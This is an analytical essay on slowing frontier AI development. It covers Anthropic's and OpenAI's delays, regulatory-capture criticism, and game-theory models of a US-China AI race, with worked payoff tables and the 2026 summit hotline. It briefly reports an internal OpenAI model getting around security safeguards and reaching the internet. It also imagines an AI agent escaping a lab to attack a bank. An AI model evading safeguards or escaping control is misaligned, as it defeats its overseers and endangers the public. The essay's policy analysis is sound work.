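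*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". For a company three months ahead of its closest rival, six weeks is nearly half the lead. Moving senior people away from building models is also a sacrifice, so these steps are better evidence of concern than an essay. But outsiders must rely on Anthropic's account of when training would otherwise have begun.

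OpenAI also held models back. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. On 28 September it halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns. Some earlier delays were involuntary. In the summer, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

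Meanwhile, the companies kept launching products. The day after halting the rollout, OpenAI introduced a personal assistant and other products at its developer conference. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. On 29 November, the company attributed Gemini's progress to self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow.

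The next day Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had released two such models only three weeks earlier. The pause lasts until Anthropic improves the software that detects misuse, and existing products remain available.

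Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, in the largest such offering on record. The company warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI postponed its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

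Anthropic's shares rose 7 or 8 per cent when it announced the training delay. If investors reward caution, a company loses less by slowing down, but one morning's trading isn't enough to establish that they do. The shares had been volatile since the offering, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. A company that waits alone loses time to rivals that keep working, so it can sincerely want a long wait for everyone and still choose a short one for itself. A company that only wanted credit for being careful might also call for a long wait and choose a short one.

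### Rules that could shut out smaller firms

*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to protect itself from competition. It objects to his proposals to restrict open-source models and to let the government block models that fail safety tests. It compares the proposals to an approval process that brand-name drug makers design to be so expensive that cheaper copies never reach the market.

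Compliance costs can favour large companies. If testing cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $100 billion, but 20 per cent for one with revenue of $100 million. A limit on the speed of AI development could also preserve the companies' current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

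Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small firms. It would still affect a smaller developer that caught up, especially one that let anyone download its models and so couldn't withdraw them later. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the programmer O'Callahan (2026), who signed the staff statement, says that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. Sincere people can still write rules that happen to protect their employer, so a better test is whether the rules also burden the leading companies, as a power to block their training and releases would.

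Huang, who opposed slowing down, also had a commercial reason for his position, since Nvidia profits when AI companies buy more chips.

### Self-regulation and the "race to the top"

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center likewise told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger. Amodei accepts much of this. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed safety regulations.

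The remaining disagreement is about what Anthropic should do in the meantime. Amodei defends a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier gives its rivals commercial reasons to copy it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they rejected know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. His own account is the main evidence for this, but if he is right, competition for staff changes the payoffs without any law, because a careless company finds it harder to hire.

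Amodei admits that a company at the front also accelerates everyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this makes the strategy a bad trade-off. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that it could set an example from second place. Several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company, and a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Either view is hard to test because nobody can observe how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

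### What slowing down would cost

Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt savers as well as AI companies. A slowdown would also delay useful inventions, and that could matter more. Amodei thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

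Suppose advanced AI would save five million lives a year, and slowing down delays it by one year. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people, the delay saves more lives than it loses as long as it cuts the chance of that disaster by more than 1 in 1,600. If the disaster would kill 80 million people, the cut has to be more than 1 in 16. People who disagree about slowing down may therefore value medical progress equally but disagree about how bad a disaster could be, or how much a year of safety work would help.

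Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He opposed a pause in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, whereas today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. No experiment has measured how much safer an extra year would make future models.

Slowing down could also increase the danger if only careful companies did it. Anthropic warned in June that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-year delay by American companies alone could erase their lead.

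## The United States and China: prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

A lasting slowdown probably needs both countries, because American companies that slowed down alone could lose their lead. An agreement needs penalties if the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a stag hunt the main difficulty is proving to each other that they will hold back. Researchers who have modelled the contest disagree mainly about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be.

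### RAND's model of two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between careful and hasty development of AGI. One of them is certain to build it first and gets A. The other can still use the technology and gets a smaller amount, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one hurries, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country hurries, both lose c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons and war.

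Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Two careful countries expect 60 each. A country that hurries alone expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, minus c, while its careful rival expects 44, minus c. If both hurry, each expects 60, minus c.

| Shared cost of haste (c) | Hurry alone (T) | Both careful (R) | Both hurry (P) | Careful alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
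| 25 | 51 | 60 | 35 | 19 | Stag hunt |

The game changes when c reaches 16, which is what a country gains by hurrying alone before it counts the harm. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt if c is the larger of the two.

Passing this threshold makes mutual caution possible, but with these numbers, caution is a country's best choice only if it believes the chance that its rival will also be cautious is at least 16/c. That is 64 per cent when c is 25, but 94 per cent when c is 17. Two countries that have only just entered a stag hunt may therefore still race.

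The model also assumes that a second hasty country adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limits. Under this assumption, a country always does better to hurry if its rival is hurrying. If the second country's haste added more than 16 to the harm, caution would be the better choice even against a hasty rival. The model further assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and agree about the risk.

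In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose between caution and haste in every round until one builds AGI, and they earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Caution is easier to sustain when AGI seems far off, because these interim earnings matter more and a country has time to respond to cheating. Mutual caution can last if the wait is long enough and being cautious together earns more per round than mutual haste.

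Even in the prisoner's dilemma with c at 10, the threat of permanent retaliation can deter cheating. If interim earnings are the same either way, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival notices is above 62.5 per cent. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each month, retaliation deters cheating as long as the rival discovers it within nine months. But in the model, the rival catches up as soon as it responds, and retaliation would be a weaker deterrent if the cheat kept its head start.

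### The argument for a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay published in August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) with not building it at all. If neither country builds it, both get 0. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount, unless the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both lose D. If the chance of that catastrophe is q, a country that builds alone expects

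(1 − q)W − qD.

This falls below zero once q exceeds W/(W + D), which makes building alone worse than mutual restraint. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, as in the table (W = 10, D = 90), the threshold is 10 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Build alone (T) | Neither builds (R) | Both build (P) | Hold back alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 |

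The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. By those estimates, an agreement with China could hold if they think a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Their companies are still building AI, which is consistent with the argument because mutual racing is also an equilibrium in a stag hunt.

The formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, so fear of Chinese dominance cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does make cooperation harder to achieve. When q is 20 per cent, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If losing were four times as bad as winning is good, that threshold would rise to 67 per cent.

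The weakest point is the comparison between D and W, because people can weigh them very differently. One reader commented that a leader might expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death, which would make winning worth far more to them. If someone thought winning was as good as a catastrophe was bad, the line would be 50 per cent, not 10.

### When one country is ahead

Both of these models treat the two countries as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one country lead. Each country either pauses to make its AI as safe as possible or races. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a country that pauses and still wins causes none. The result depends on how much a catastrophe would cost compared with the value of winning safely, and it takes one of four forms:

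- In "safe harmony", both countries pause.
- In "preemption", both race, and no other outcome is stable.
- In "trust", both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In "subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion is possible because the two countries have different incentives to rush. The leader will probably win anyway, so cutting corners adds danger for little benefit. For the laggard, cutting corners while the leader pauses may be the best chance of overtaking.

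The next table applies the model's formulas to a winner-take-all contest in which the countries are moderately uncertain about what winning requires. In the last column, the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of a safe win | Countries level | One country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
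| 2 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

These thresholds are low. Two evenly matched countries could sustain a joint pause once a catastrophe was about 0.76 times as bad as a safe win is good, and human extinction would surely be worse than that. But in the model, countries give up little when they both pause, because one of them still ends up with superintelligence safely and gets the full prize. A moratorium that kept everyone from building it for decades would be worth much less to a government that wanted the prize.

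The 15 per cent figure is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of researchers. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction at around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome about as bad. The surveys asked about AI in general and did not compare racing with pausing. With a risk of 5 per cent, the threshold for level countries would rise from 0.76 to 1.2. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe.

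The paper argues that governments are taking the danger more seriously, which would make a pause more likely. Its evidence includes the international safety summits of 2023 and 2024 and President Joe Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall.

### Why a pact might not hold

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against relying on a treaty in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". If so, W would rise along with D, and the threshold might hardly move. He thought a country could break out of an agreement too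 easily, by using AI to speed up its research until it had a decisive advantage. He added that countries had struggled to agree on climate change, which he considered a much easier problem.

The commentator Hunter Ash, whom the same essay quotes, objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and if it does use them, its rivals can retaliate. Ash argues that building superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that kept its promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with. He also thinks a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce.

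The essay replies that in a stag hunt neither country wants to break the agreement, because the catastrophe would hit it too. As with rival firms, this holds only if both governments think the risk is high enough. With the payoffs in the essay's table, a government that put the risk at 5 per cent would gain by breaking the agreement.

The temptation to build alone could also grow during a pause. If safety research cut the risk from 20 to 5 per cent, the payoff for building alone would rise from −10 to 5, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. A pact that needed little enforcement at first might therefore need a lot once the research succeeded, unless the countries had agreed in advance how to share what they built.

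Checking compliance would be difficult. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that better algorithms could eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what its computers are doing. Abraham and colleagues also conclude that countries need a way to verify each other's commitments, even when both would prefer to be careful.

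Aschenbrenner instead proposed that the United States race to a comfortable lead, use some of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes that China would not attack before it fell hopelessly behind and that Washington would use its lead to make AI safer. They doubt that either country would start a war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But they think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Another problem, in the model with a leader and a laggard, is that a comfortable lead gives the leader room to pause but can give the laggard a stronger reason to race.

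### Caring about relative power

This section has so far assumed that each country wants the best result for itself, whatever the other gets. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that insecure states ask instead which of them will gain more. Robert Powell replied in 1991 that this concern matters mainly when a rival could turn its gains into a military threat. A rival could plausibly do that with gains from superintelligence.

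With RAND's numbers, the incentive to hurry grows if each country subtracts some fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. Hurrying alone becomes more attractive because it lowers the rival's expected winnings as well as raising the country's own. The shared harm also deters each country less, because its rival suffers it too.

| Weight each country puts on its rival's payoff | Shared cost (c) above which mutual caution can hold |
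|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| A quarter | 27 |
| A half | 48 |
| Three quarters | 112 |
| The same as on its own | None is high enough |

In the last row, a disaster that hurts both countries equally doesn't matter to either. Each can gain only what the other loses, so no agreement could benefit both, and they are no longer in a social dilemma. Few governments would be so indifferent to shared ruin, but a milder version of this attitude is easy to imagine. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. Rendall and colleagues quote this warning and compare the attitude it describes to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

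Concern for relative power also makes it harder to agree on the terms of a pause. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, and China might reject permanent inferiority, as Japan did when it left the Washington Naval Treaty. American policymakers would find it just as hard to accept a pause that let China catch up first.

### Can talk of a race start one?

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that describing AI as a race for strategic advantage could be dangerous even if no race was under way. Such talk could discourage cooperation and persuade countries that they had no time for safety.

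The damage hostile speeches do depends on the game. In the RAND stag hunt with c at 25, each country needs to be 64 per cent sure that the other will be careful. If hostile speeches lowered that confidence from 70 to 60 per cent on both sides, both countries would start to hurry, and each would take the other's haste as proof that it had been right. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the same speeches would change nothing. If the contest is a stag hunt, people who call it a prisoner's dilemma could therefore help to cause the haste they expect.

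Rendall and colleagues argue that most of the talk of an AI race comes from the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They see no public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the claim that China is racing for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Some of these organisations are technology companies, which benefit if the government believes that regulation would help China.

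There is a precedent for exaggerated fears. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful.

But China could still be racing despite the lack of public evidence. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, stayed largely hidden for about sixteen years. Some Chinese companies are openly ambitious. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, along with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan, not the government's, but companies' plans are also a large part of what people mean by the American race.

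### The capability gap and the chip controls

Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead suggests that the contest is close but not level. The size of the lead affects what diplomats would have to achieve. If the countries are nearly level, each has to convince the other that it will pause. If the United States is well ahead, it needs less reassurance, and a pause depends on whether China fears a catastrophe enough to give up its chance of overtaking. Any estimate based on released models could also miss what either side keeps private.

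Since October 2022, the United States has tried to preserve its lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. But Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened the rules, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that Washington has not fully committed to a race. Washington tightened the rules again in November 2026, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new curbs could strain relations. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over chips was still unresolved when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

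Chip controls could make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing. In the model with a leader and a laggard, suppose the leader's chance of winning rises from even to 73 per cent. The leader will then pause even if its rival races, once a catastrophe is 0.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, down from 2.2 times in an even contest. But the laggard's threshold for joining a pause rises from 0.76 to 1.6 times. The controls may also convince Beijing that Washington wants to keep it permanently weaker, which is another instance of the security dilemma.

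Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety. He also wants it to keep its export controls, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. These two policies are consistent if the controls allow more time for safety work, but they would be hard to present to China as an offer between equals.

### The September summit and the incident hotline

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House used Trump's term "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces,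 according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert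 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked an American bank, China could warn the United States before American officials mistook it for a deliberate attack. But a hotline wouldn't reduce the reward for racing, and it relies on each country to report its own failures, so it wouldn't reveal a secret training run. It may help most with a later agreement by giving the two governments practice working together. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

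### What the two governments say about the risk

In the models, much depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. But Bessent has spoken of shared risks, so the administration's position is less clear than Trump's remarks suggest.

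Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it always under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That principle covers military use of AI and does not address how fast anyone develops it.

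Taken at face value, these statements suggest that the two governments are playing different games. Trump's remarks imply that he thinks the risk is low, which makes racing attractive whatever China does, while Xi's are at least compatible with a stag hunt. But both men have reasons to talk this way regardless of what they believe. A pause would help the country that is behind by stopping the country ahead from extending its lead, so the country ahead has a reason to oppose one. Actions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence, such as China holding back its most capable models or the United States letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.
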